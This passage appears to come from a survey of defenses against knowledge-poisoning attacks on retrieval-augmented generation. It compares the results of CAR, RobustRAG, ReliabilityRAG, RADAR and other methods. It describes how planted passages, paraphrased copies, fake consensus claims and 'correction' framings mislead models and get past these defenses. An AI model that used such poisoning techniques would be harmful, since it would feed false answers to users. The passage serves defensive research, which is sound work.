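Weller and colleagues tested the defense on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with Wikipedia as the corpus. They used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) and ATLAS, two generators that were among the best of their time. Both read 100 passages per question and produce short answers.

To simulate an attack, they took Wikipedia pages retrieved for the original question and replaced the correct answer throughout each page with another name, date or number of the same type. They poisoned between 1 and 100 pages per question. If one of the new questions led back to a poisoned page, the retriever returned the altered text.

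The evaluation includes only questions that the undefended generator had answered correctly on the clean corpus. EM before the attack is therefore 100 by construction, and a score of 50 means half of the answers stayed correct. This makes the damage easy to see but leaves out the questions the generator had got wrong, where a second search might have helped or made no difference.

The table gives the EM scores for FiD. The "CAR only" columns are for a variant in which the generator sees only the original 100 passages. In this variant it presumably answers the new questions, since asking the same question about the same passages ten times would change nothing.

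| Poisoned articles | TriviaQA, no defense | TriviaQA, CAR only | TriviaQA, CAR and new search | NQ, no defense | NQ, CAR only | NQ, CAR and new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 50.1 | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 17.5 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 31.6 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 9.1 |

The largest gain from the full method is 19.4 points, on TriviaQA with 100 poisoned articles. On NQ, the gain is about 14 points with one to three poisoned articles and shrinks to between 6 and 7 with 20 or more. TriviaQA has many more passages that contain the answer, which probably explains why the gain holds up better there and why a new search still finds useful passages when the original ones are all poisoned.

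With few poisoned articles, nearly all of the improvement came from counting how often an answer recurred. On NQ with one poisoned article, the variant without a new search scored slightly higher than the full method. Retrieving new passages without counting did not help at that level of poisoning. A plain majority vote over the new searches scored 83.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 87.0 for no defense.

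With heavy poisoning, the result was reversed. At 100 poisoned articles on TriviaQA, a system that picked one new question at random and used the answer its passages led to scored 28.9, most of the way to the full method's 33.2. At that level, every passage retrieved by the original question is poisoned, so those passages contain no correct answers to count.

Some answers remained correct with 100 articles poisoned for reasons unrelated to the defense. Weller and colleagues examined 20 questions that FiD still answered correctly without the defense. In 65% of them, the answer came from the model's parametric knowledge, as with "In which country is Dubrovnik?" In the other 35%, the attack had missed a variant of the answer, for example by replacing "Charleston dance" but not "Charleston".

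ATLAS did better overall, and the defense helped it too. With 100 poisoned articles, EM rose from 29.3 to 47.2 on TriviaQA and from 7.8 to 17.5 on NQ. Using Vicuna, a small open model, instead of GPT-3 to write the new questions changed the full method's scores with FiD by at most four points.

The defense raises scores, but they remain low. With ten poisoned articles on NQ, the defended FiD kept only 18.5% of its correct answers, twice as many as without the defense.

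The paper's examples suggest that some of the benefit came from ranking. In one, the question was which river Ed Stafford, a British ex-soldier, walked from end to end. The poisoned page about Stafford named the "Panthers River", and FiD repeated it. Searching with a reworded question moved the unpoisoned page for "Walking the Amazon" to the top of the results, and FiD answered "Amazon". Both pages were in the top three for both questions, so the new search only changed their order.

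The full method needs one call to a language model to write the questions, then ten more searches and ten more runs of the generator. If passages are 100 words long, that adds about 100,000 words of input per question, which took little compute with FiD but takes much more with a large modern model. An operator can reduce the extra compute by searching again only when the first answer fails CAR. Weller and colleagues also found that even one new question worked better than no defense, and that the score rose with each question added.

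### How a real attacker would differ

Weller's simulated attacker only edits existing pages. It doesn't add documents, repeat the false answer to raise its count, or try to guess the new questions. The replacement answers were also easy to reject, because few other passages are likely to mention a "Panthers River", or to give "Boutros" as the first name of the singer Van Morrison, as another poisoned page did.

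The simulation was harsher than most attacks in one respect, because each edit replaced the true answer with a false one. An attacker who can only add documents leaves every genuine passage in place.

The bigger problem is that a new question can still retrieve the documents an attacker has added. In the Wikipedia test, the false text was on particular pages, and a different question could lead to other pages. Texts like those of Zou and colleagues match the meaning of the question, and paraphrasing the question weakened their attack only a little. Many of GPT-3's new questions were close to paraphrases, such as "What is the most populous city in Turkey?" for "What is the largest city in Turkey?" Questions that approach the subject differently, through Ann Dunham for example, should work better. Weller and colleagues did not test their defense against such documents or an attacker who knew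 about the defense.

The method also assumes that the corpus repeats the answer, so Weller and colleagues expect it to work less well for subjects that few pages mention. They measured repetition within Wikipedia, where one person with an editing account can reach every page. Agreement between two collections maintained by different people would be stronger evidence, because the attacker would have to poison both.

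### Searching for each candidate answer

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later defense, also searches a second time, but it puts the suspected answers into the query. It starts with five retrieved documents and drops any that share too few words with the question or suspiciously many, since an attacker may have filled a document with the question's words. The generator then answers from each remaining document separately. If one document leads to "Sam Altman" and another to "Tim Cook", a language model writes one query about each, and the retriever searches the same corpus again.

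The second search excludes the documents that produced the candidate answers, so a poisoned document cannot serve as evidence for its own claim. CAR does not exclude them, so a poisoned passage counts toward the total for the answer it suggested. After the second search, the generator filters the new documents for conflicting or unsupported claims, separately writes down information from its training, and combines the two into a final answer.

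The exclusion only works if the attacker has planted few documents. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the attacker planted at most five per question, and the first search returned five documents. When all five were poisoned and passed the word-overlap filter, the exclusion removed every poisoned document for that question before the second search. An attacker who planted ten would have some left, and a query that names the false answer would be likely to retrieve them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the second batch can also be poisoned.

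A smaller gap is that the method, as written, excludes only documents that passed the first filter. A document that the filter dropped for sharing too many words with the original question could come back in the second search, with its different query, and the filter would have to catch it again.

### Retrieving more passages for the same question

A simpler approach is to keep the original question and retrieve more passages, in the hope that genuine ones outnumber the false ones. Published tests of this seem to contradict each other because they changed different things.

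| Test | Poisoned texts | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | One fake document per question | More passages, with GPT-3.5 limited to 10 | EM losses about the same or larger |
| Zou and colleagues | Five per question | 50 passages instead of 5 | Attack success on HotpotQA down from 99% to 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues, older attack | One per question | 10 passages instead of 5, and five correct texts added to the corpus | Attack success down from 69% to 14% (NQ), 83% to 1% (HotpotQA) and 69% to 17% (MS-MARCO) |
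| Zhang and colleagues, CorruptRAG | One per question | 5 to 30 passages | Attack success about the same |
| Geng and colleagues | 100 shared by 500 questions | 30 to 50 passages | Attack success up on three datasets, slightly down on HotpotQA but above 95% |

In the test by Zou and colleagues, retrieving more passages cut the poisoned share from nearly all to about a tenth. The attacker can restore the original share by planting more texts, which takes fewer resources than having the generator read the longer list for every question.

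Pan and colleagues started with a much smaller share of fake passages, so there was less to dilute. They attribute the lack of benefit to generators of this kind relying on a few highly relevant passages, however many they receive. Retrieving more adds passages at the bottom of the ranking and doesn't change the fake one's rank.

Zhang and colleagues also added five correct texts per question, so their strong result does not show that retrieving more is enough. An ordinary search rarely finds that many. When they checked 50 NQ questions on a clean corpus, most had fewer than three passages among the top five that supported the right answer. Their test shows what happens when the correct answer is as easy to find as the false one, which is what a defender hopes to achieve by retrieving more.

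Attack success depends on more than the share of poisoned passages. With their own attack, CorruptRAG, retrieving 30 passages instead of 5 cut that share from a fifth to a thirtieth but had almost no effect on attack success, probably because the poisoned text describes the genuine passages as outdated.

More retrieval can also bring in more poison, as Geng, Wang and colleagues found in *UniC-RAG* (2025).

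One attack used 100 poisoned texts, each targeting several of 500 questions and all pushing the same output, so a longer list of results is more likely to include one. On a Wikipedia corpus of 48 million passages, retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 raised the share of questions with at least one poisoned text in the results from 87.6% to 93.0%, and attack success from 68.2% to 77.0%. The default texts contain an instruction to show the user a link, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work with false facts. The retrieval effect would be the same for an attacker who spreads one false claim over many documents.

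The tests suggest that retrieving more passages helps when the attacker has few documents, the additional passages state the right answer, and the poisoned text doesn't discredit those passages. An operator can check in advance only whether the additional passages state the right answer. Pan and colleagues found that, on a clean corpus, the first passage containing the right answer ranked 8th on average for Wikipedia questions and 18th for news, so a system that retrieves only five passages will often miss it.

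The Wikipedia experiments by Weller and colleagues also suggest that how a system uses its passages matters at least as much as how many it has. FiD already had 100 passages for every question, but one poisoned article still halved its number of correct answers on NQ. Counting recovered about 15 points using the same passages.

Newer defenses therefore retrieve more documents and then filter them. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes RAGuard, which retrieves a larger set and removes suspicious passages based on their perplexity and similarity to each other. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicates from the larger set, groups the remaining documents by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated, all without extra language-model calls. Its stated weaknesses are that a few poisoned documents may not form a visible group, and that genuine documents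 that agree closely can look like a coordinated attack. CAR, by contrast, treats close agreement between documents as a reason to trust an answer.

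## Answering from separate groups of documents and combining the answers

CAR counts how many passages contain an answer, but the model still generates that answer from all the passages together. Every word can depend on every passage, so a false passage's influence has no fixed limit.

The alternative is to run the generator several times, each time on a different group of passages, and combine the answers. A poisoned passage can then affect only the answer from its own group, even if it repeats its claim ten times or dismisses every other source.

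### Taking a vote

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* describes the simplest version, called divide-and-vote. The system sorts the retrieved passages into k groups by relevance, gets an answer from each group and picks the most common one:

a_v = argmax_{a_j} Σ_{i=1}^{k} I(a_i = a_j)

Here a_1 to a_k are the answers, and I(a_i = a_j) is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a_j, and argmax selects the answer with the most votes. The published results use five groups of ten passages, which was the best of several configurations.

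| Kind of false text | EM without voting | EM with voting |
|---|---|---|
| A document written to support a false answer | 30.07 | 33.33 |
| A genuine passage with a few details changed | 27.33 | 30.67 |
| The false answer repeated in ten wordings | 23.67 | 29.00 |

Voting recovered between a third and a half of the EM lost to the false texts. It helped against all three kinds of false text, while the general caution helped against only one.

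The comparison may not be fair. The table's caption gives the baseline as FiD with 50 passages, but the baseline scores match those of GPT-3.5 with 10 passages in the paper's main results. If GPT-3.5 was the baseline, the voting system used five times as many passages, and some of the gain may have come from the extra passages. FiD with 100 passages and no defense scored 42.27, 42.80 and 30.53 against the same false texts, so changing the reader helped more than voting did. Pan and colleagues do not report how voting affects answers on a clean corpus.

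### Combining answers with different wording

Like exact-match (EM) scoring, a vote on exact text counts the same answer in different words as two answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has two methods that avoid this problem. Both first divide the k retrieved passages into groups of ω passages that are next to each other in the ranking. In most of the tests k is 10 and ω is 1, so the generator reads each passage alone.

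Keyword aggregation works on finished answers:

1. The generator answers from each group, or replies "I don't know".
2. Software extracts the keywords and short phrases from each answer. It counts each one once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
3. The software drops every keyword with a count below μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of groups that gave an answer. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3.
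4. The generator answers the question again from the remaining keywords, in alphabetical order, without seeing any passages.

Decoding aggregation builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the generator computes the probability of every next token for each group separately, and the system adds these probabilities across groups. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the system uses the token with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the token that the generator would choose with no passages. The margin is 0 for short answers and 1 or 4 for biographies, where the generator can often supply the connecting words without passages. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

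### What certified accuracy proves

Certifiable robustness is a proof that the answer to a particular question will meet a minimum quality, whatever an attacker writes in up to k′ of the retrieved passages. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defense, the model and the question. An ordinary test shows only that a defense withstood the attacks tested. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test questions for which the answer is provably correct whatever the attacker writes in those passages.

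The proof is easiest to follow for a plain majority vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten genuine passages about who runs OpenAI and reads them one at a time, and that seven lead to "Sam Altman", two to "Mira Murati", who briefly held the post in 2023, and one to "I don't know". An attacker then gets one poisoned passage into the top ten, pushing out the lowest-ranked genuine passage, which had led to Altman. Altman still leads Murati by six votes to two among the nine remaining genuine passages.

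The poisoned passage can add only one vote, however it is worded, because it appears in only one of the ten prompts and cannot change the other nine answers. That vote could give "Tim Cook" a total of one or Murati a total of three, but Altman wins in every case. In general, the winning answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of poisoned ones.

Each additional poisoned passage adds a false vote and removes a genuine one. The table assumes that every genuine passage pushed out supported Altman. The last two columns show the best case, in which all ten original genuine passages supported him.

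| Poisoned passages | Genuine votes left, Altman to Murati | Altman guaranteed? | Genuine votes left, best case | Altman guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 2 | Yes | 9 to 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 to 2 | Yes | 8 to 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 to 2 | No | 7 to 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 to 2 | No | 6 to 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 to 2 | No | 5 to 0 | No |

When five of ten passages are poisoned, the answer from the genuine passages can only tie with the poisoned answer, even if all five genuine passages agree. Xiang and colleagues found the same limit for RobustRAG, whose certified accuracy fell to zero at that point.

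The proof for keywords is similar. If the threshold is two, a keyword found in two or more genuine answers is always kept, because the attacker cannot lower its count. "Cook" is always removed because it occurs only in the answer from the poisoned passage. The attacker can only affect whether borderline keywords are kept, by raising their count from one to two. The certification procedure therefore generates a final answer for every combination of borderline keywords and certifies the question if all the answers are correct. For decoding with a margin of 0, the leading token's total must at every step exceed the runner-up's by more than the number of poisoned passages.

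The keyword proof holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of poisoned passages, and the published settings do not ensure this. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 2 when ten passages produce answers but only 1 when five do, which lets every keyword from a single poisoned passage survive. The certification procedure as printed does not exclude this case, so some certified keyword results may be too high unless the code handles it separately. The decoding method does not use this threshold.

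Certification also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, so developers can use it to compare defenses on a test set but not to check whether the answer to a live question is safe.

### How RobustRAG performed

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, with ten passages per question from Google Search. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, keyword aggregation reached 71% accuracy on clean passages and 38% certified accuracy against one poisoned passage. Decoding aggregation reached 62% and 37%, respectively. Ordinary RAG reached 69% on clean passages and had no certified accuracy. On NQ, certified accuracy ranged from 26% to 36% across two open models and both aggregation methods.

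Accuracy on clean passages sometimes fell more, as with GPT-3.5 on RealtimeQA, where keyword aggregation lowered it from 65% to 56%. Certified accuracy also depends on what the attacker can do. For Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation, it drops from 38% to 28% if the attacker can rewrite a genuine passage rather than add a new one, because the attacker can then destroy one of the best passages.

The paper's summary says that RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90% to about 10%, but the "over 90%" comes from attacks with hidden instructions. Across three datasets and two open models, attacks with false text succeeded on 37% to 86% of questions without the defense and 0% to 15% with it. These tests were demanding in one respect, because the single poisoned passage repeated its false content up to ten times. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, decoding aggregation kept accuracy at 56% under the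 false-text attack, compared with 16% for ordinary RAG. Its certified accuracy was 37%, so the most damaging passage anyone could write would leave accuracy between 37% and 56%.

### Too few useful passages

These methods work only if the genuine passages that help answer the question outnumber the poisoned ones. Genuine passages on other matters don't count, because the model answers "I don't know" from them and that isn't a vote. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, measured what share of documents from Google Search contained the correct answer word for word. The average was 26% for RealtimeQA, 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three documents in ten. That is enough to outvote one poisoned document but perhaps not two or three that agree. The five texts that Zou and colleagues planted for each question would outvote the genuine documents, and the system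 would give the false answer.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine facts. Suppose the question is which university OpenAI's chief executive attended. One passage identifies Altman as chief executive, and another states that he went to Stanford. A model given only one of these passages cannot answer unless it learned the other fact in training.

Larger groups make it more likely that both facts needed for an answer end up together, but they leave fewer votes. With three passages per group, ten passages form only four groups. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, decoding aggregation had lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Groups of three removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones first.

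The loss on such questions may be smaller than this argument implies. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested keyword aggregation on similar questions from HotpotQA. Accuracy on clean documents fell from 55% to 44% with Vicuna-7B but rose from 55% to 57% with Mistral-7B. The final list can include keywords from several documents, which may let the generator combine some of the facts.

### Filtering out contradictions

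RobustRAG builds its final answer from a few keywords or from pooled probabilities, so it loses much of the detail in the documents. ReliabilityRAG uses separate answers only to choose documents, then gives the chosen documents to the generator together. It first gets an answer from each document and drops the documents that lead to "I don't know". A natural language inference (NLI) model then classifies each pair of answers as agreeing, contradicting each other or neither. The system keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions among their answers. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents.

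With a perfect contradiction checker, this method removes every poisoned document as long as fewer than half are poisoned. The genuine documents all agree, so they form a set with more than half of the documents. Any set of agreeing documents that includes a poisoned one must exclude all the genuine ones, so it is smaller.

Shen and colleagues prove that even with an imperfect checker, the chance that a poisoned document gets through approaches zero as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and the checker's error rates are low enough. The proof assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one attacker writes several similar documents. It also requires the checker's rate of false alarms between genuine answers to fall as the number of documents rises. The rate must be below about 6% with eight genuine documents and below about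 3% with 16. In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a checker that missed 20% to 40% of real contradictions, the method worked with up to about three poisoned documents out of ten. All these counts include only documents relevant to the question, which are usually a minority of those retrieved.

This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It depends on how well the checker handles text an attacker wrote to fool it, and it covers which documents reach the generator, not whether the final answer is correct.

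ReliabilityRAG still performed better than RobustRAG in most cases. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents from RealtimeQA, its accuracy on clean documents was 76%, compared with 77% for ordinary RAG and 71% for RobustRAG. One false document at the top of the ranking lowered ReliabilityRAG to 70%, ordinary RAG to 45% and RobustRAG to 67%. One at the bottom left ReliabilityRAG at 76% but lowered ordinary RAG to 55% and RobustRAG to 68%. The advantage over RobustRAG was largest for biographies, where a judge model scored ReliabilityRAG's output at 79 to 80 out of 100 under attack and RobustRAG's at 61 to 65.

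ReliabilityRAG's weak point is a false document at the top rank, because the method relies more on high-ranked documents. For large collections, it samples 20 pairs of documents, favoring higher ranks, and looks for contradictions among the 20 resulting answers. In theory, if poisoned documents have a tenth of the sampling weight, there is about a 98% chance that at least half of the pairs contain none of them. A single top-ranked document among 50 has roughly that weight. But when Shen and colleagues put a document with hidden instructions at the top, it ended up in the final selection for 61% of questions, compared with 12% at rank 25 and less than 1% at rank 50. The 61% is probably so high because most genuine documents did not answer the question and dropped out, so the malicious one made up a much larger share of what remained.

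Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making their top ranks hard to reach. That protection does not carry over to a company's own dense retriever, which ranks documents by similarity alone. Even in their own tests, Shen and colleagues used a reranker that scored relevance, not trustworthiness, and placed the malicious documents at chosen ranks by hand.

Another of their experiments suggests that the contradiction checker contributes less than the theory implies. They reversed each of its verdicts with a probability of one half, which made the verdicts random. When the lowest-ranked of ten documents contained hidden instructions, accuracy was 51% with random verdicts, 60% with the working checker and 12% with no defense. Most of the protection in that case must have come from other steps, such as getting a separate answer from each document and preferring higher-ranked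 documents.

### Weighing disagreement and remembering earlier answers

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, also compare separate answers with an NLI model, but they use its scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict. RADAR labels each document as reliable (y = 1) or unreliable (y = 0) so as to minimize a total cost:

E(y) = Σ_i [y_i F_i + (1 − y_i) S_i] + Σ_{i,j} M_ij |y_i − y_j|

F_i is the penalty for keeping document i, and it is high if the document's answer contradicts answers that many others support. S_i is the penalty for dropping it, which is high if its answer has broad support and the document ranks well. M_ij is the penalty for separating documents i and j when their answers agree. A standard algorithm, min-cut, quickly finds the exact labeling with the lowest total penalty. It is exact only with respect to the formula, so that labeling can still include a false document,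 and the main results contain no certified accuracy.

RADAR also has a memory for questions that users ask repeatedly while the evidence changes. It treats its previous answer as another document in the comparison. The system's confidence in that answer is πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)), where π is how well the earlier documents supported the answer and L is how well the new ones support it. If π is 0.7 and L is 0.6, confidence rises to 0.78. If L is only 0.2, it falls to 0.37, and the system is more likely to discard the old answer.

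Chen and colleagues compared the defenses using DeepSeek as the generator. The table shows accuracy followed by attack success when the false text is ranked first. The first two result columns are for RealtimeQA, and the third is for 500 questions whose answers change over time.

| Defense | 10 documents | 50 documents | Changing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38%, 57% | 44%, 53% | 26%, 53% |
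| RobustRAG | 62%, 13% | 67%, 20% | 45%, 34% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70%, 14% | 64%, 19% | 54%, 28% |
| RADAR | 70%, 11% | 71%, 7% | 64%, 18% |

With ten documents, RADAR and ReliabilityRAG perform too similarly to tell which is better. RADAR's lead is clearer with 50 documents and with changing evidence, but the changing-evidence test favors RADAR because the other defenses received all the documents from earlier dates, including the false ones, along with the new ones, while RADAR kept only its previous answer.

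The memory could also help an attacker, because a false answer that gets through the first time somebody asks a question becomes part of the evidence the next time. Chen and colleagues tested an attack designed to confuse the contradiction checker by making the generator answer "A or B" when A was correct. It raised the attack success rate by at most three percentage points, but it used hidden instructions and did not target the memory.

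### Choosing the most typical documents

PRA-RAG compares groups of documents by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the documents' meanings, instead of generating an answer from each group. It forms all 56 possible sets of three from eight retrieved documents and joins the three embeddings in each set into one longer list. It then picks the set at the center of the smallest region that contains more than half of the 56. The generator receives an average of the chosen set's three embeddings, weighted by how similar each document is to the question.

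The method depends on most of the sets containing no poisoned document. With one poisoned document among eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. The main tests use a poisoning rate of 20%, which for eight documents falls between one and two poisoned documents.

Tan and colleagues guarantee a limit on the angle by which poisoning can shift the combined embedding. This gives little assurance about the answer. Even a small shift could change it, since "Sam Altman runs OpenAI" and "Tim Cook runs OpenAI" may have similar embeddings. The calculated limits are also loose. For Mistral-7B on NQ, the average limit under the attack by Zou and colleagues is 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, and some limits for Vicuna-7B exceed 90 degrees, the angle between unrelated embeddings.

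On MS-MARCO with Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG cut the success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues from 33% to 1%, while RobustRAG cut it to 7%. Accuracy was 68% with PRA-RAG, 40% with RobustRAG and 35% without a defense. (The abstract pairs 1% attack success with 71% accuracy, but no result in the main table has both figures.) On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, attack success was 3% with PRA-RAG and 24% with RobustRAG, but PRA-RAG answered only 37% of questions correctly, compared with RobustRAG's 56%.

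Tan and colleagues also report attack success of 0% to 9% with GPT-5-mini, the newest model in their tests. They give no figures for GPT-5-mini without the defense, so it is unclear how much of this low rate is due to PRA-RAG. They also do not explain in the main text how the model received an averaged embedding, which OpenAI's API does not accept as input to its language models.

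## When agreement between documents misleads

CAR, majority voting and contradiction filtering all treat agreement between documents as a sign of truth. That inference is reliable only if errors in different documents are independent and most of the documents that address the question give the correct answer.

Suppose five documents answer a question, and every document that is wrong gives the same wrong answer. If each has an 80% chance of being right, and one document's mistake makes no other mistake more likely, then the chance that at least three are right is

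10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If a single document is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among five copies of it is also right 80% of the time, because the copies are either all right or all wrong.

| Five documents | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent, each right 80% of the time | 94% |
| Two copies of one document, three independent | 90% |
| Three copies of one document, two independent | 80% |
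| Five copies of one document | 80% |
| All independent, each right 20% of the time | 6% |

Three copies are as bad as five because they always outvote the other two documents. In the last row, extra documents make the result worse, because a single document would be right 20% of the time and a majority of three about 10%.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and was missing many of the matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs they labeled, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 31 shared licensed text, press releases or republished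 articles. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login pages. Removing the boilerplate left the overall figure at 18.9%.

They also tested whether language models count copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them as reports from invented outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

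| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better: its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and it rejected or declined to judge every claim that came with the note. But it accepted all 80 claims when the three reports were worded differently, although nothing showed that the reports were independent.

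*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models discount exact repetitions. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models prefer paraphrased repetition to distinct evidence when nothing in the prompt conflicts, but resist the repetition more when the prompt contains an explicit contradiction. Some models have apparently learned to discount verbatim copies, but an attacker can easily get around this by rewording the text.

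### Several poisoned documents that agree

A few planted passages can make up a large share of what the retriever returns, even in a very large corpus. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three differently worded passages per NQ question in a system that retrieves five. At least one reached the top five for 94.1% of questions, and all three did for 52.9%, giving the attacker a majority of the retrieved passages. These rates may be somewhat high, because the passages were added directly to a pool of 50 candidates, skipping the first round of retrieval.

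RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG performed identically in this test. The attack succeeded against them 23% of the time when one poisoned passage reached the top five, 52% with two and 59% with three. Two poisoned passages out of five can be enough to mislead the model when some of the genuine ones don't answer the question. Across all questions with at least one poisoned passage in the results, the attack succeeded 51% of the time with either defense and 58% without. Both defenses also lowered accuracy on clean documents from 33% to 22%.

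A defense that relies on agreement can do worse than no defense. *GuardRAG* compares defenses on HotpotQA with GPT-4o and ten candidate documents. With three poisoned documents per question, ReliabilityRAG cut the attack success rate from 32% to 16%. With five, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 30% against the undefended system. Cordon-MAS has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found that mutually supporting documents passed its audit 70.3% of the time.

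### One document that claims wide agreement

An attacker can plant one document that claims a consensus instead of planting several that agree. The attack in *ToxicRAG* presents the false answer as a recent correction that several named authorities have accepted. It succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset and model. In the same tests, a single document of the type Zou and colleagues used succeeded on 22% to 46% of questions.

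Those rates come from tests that favored the attacker. The corpora held between 115 and 9,139 genuine passages instead of millions, and the tests included no defenses. Varying the number of authorities from 5 to 25 also made little difference, so it is unclear how much the claimed consensus contributes. The account of a correction may account for most of the effect, as in CorruptRAG. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing authenticates the claim.

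Reading documents separately should weaken this attack, but CAR may not. In one example from *ToxicRAG*, the false answer is another actor from the film in question, whose name would appear in many genuine passages.

### Subjects with few documents

A search for a local official or a minor researcher may return no genuine page that answers the question. If the model picks the answer that the most pages support, a single planted page is then enough to determine it.

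The invented people in the tests by Metales and colleagues are the extreme case, because the models could know nothing about them. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims. They accepted true and false claims about these people at nearly the same rates under every condition, so the reports were their only basis for judging the claims.

In the first hours after a news event, 20 outlets may carry a story they all took from one agency. A redundancy check would count 20 confirmations, although the story is as likely to be wrong as a single report. Requiring several independent sources would avoid this mistake but would also reject most true facts about little-known people.

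### Facts that have changed

Suppose a company replaced its chief executive yesterday, and nine of the ten retrieved pages still name the previous one. Nobody copied or lied, and each page was correct when it was written. But the same change made all nine outdated, so their errors are not independent. A majority vote returns the old name by nine to one, and the wide margin that would protect a correct answer from poisoned documents makes this outdated answer hard to overturn.

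Preferring newer documents would fix this, but it would also help an attacker who presents a false claim as an update. Models have trouble telling false updates from genuine ones. When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 three identical reports that contradicted a well-known fact, it accepted 24% of the lies and 20% of the genuine updates. With three differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of the lies and 41% of the updates. Adding reports made both models accept more lies and more updates.

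### Uneven support and debate between documents

Sometimes the minority document is right because it answers a different reading of the question. The basketball player Michael Jordan was born in 1963 and the professor Michael Jordan in 1956, so a question about "Michael Jordan" has two correct answers, one of which is much easier to find. Wang, Prasad and colleagues built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 such questions, for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). Each question has, on average, 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. They made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one.

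Their defense, MADAM-RAG, has the documents debate:

1. A separate agent reads each document and answers from it alone. All the agents run on the same language model.
2. An aggregator summarizes the answers, explains which ones it accepts and considers whether they concern different people or things.
3. Each agent reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last summary is the response.

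The table compares exact-match scores on RAMDocs for MADAM-RAG, for reading all documents together, and for Astute RAG. Astute RAG groups the documents with the model's own knowledge and picks the most reliable group.

| Model | All documents together | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

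The gains are modest, and no system gets more than about a third of the questions right.

Two further experiments with Llama 3.3 changed the balance of documents on 200 questions, each with two valid answers. In one, a single document supported one valid answer, while the number supporting the other rose from one to three. None of the documents were false, but accuracy still fell by up to 8% when the model read them all together, because it tended to drop the answer with less support. Accuracy fell less with MADAM-RAG.

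In the other experiment, each valid answer had one supporting document, and Wang and colleagues added one, two and then three documents that supported a false answer. With three, the false answer had more documents than the two valid answers combined. Accuracy dropped by 46% both when the model read all documents together and when it used Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest.

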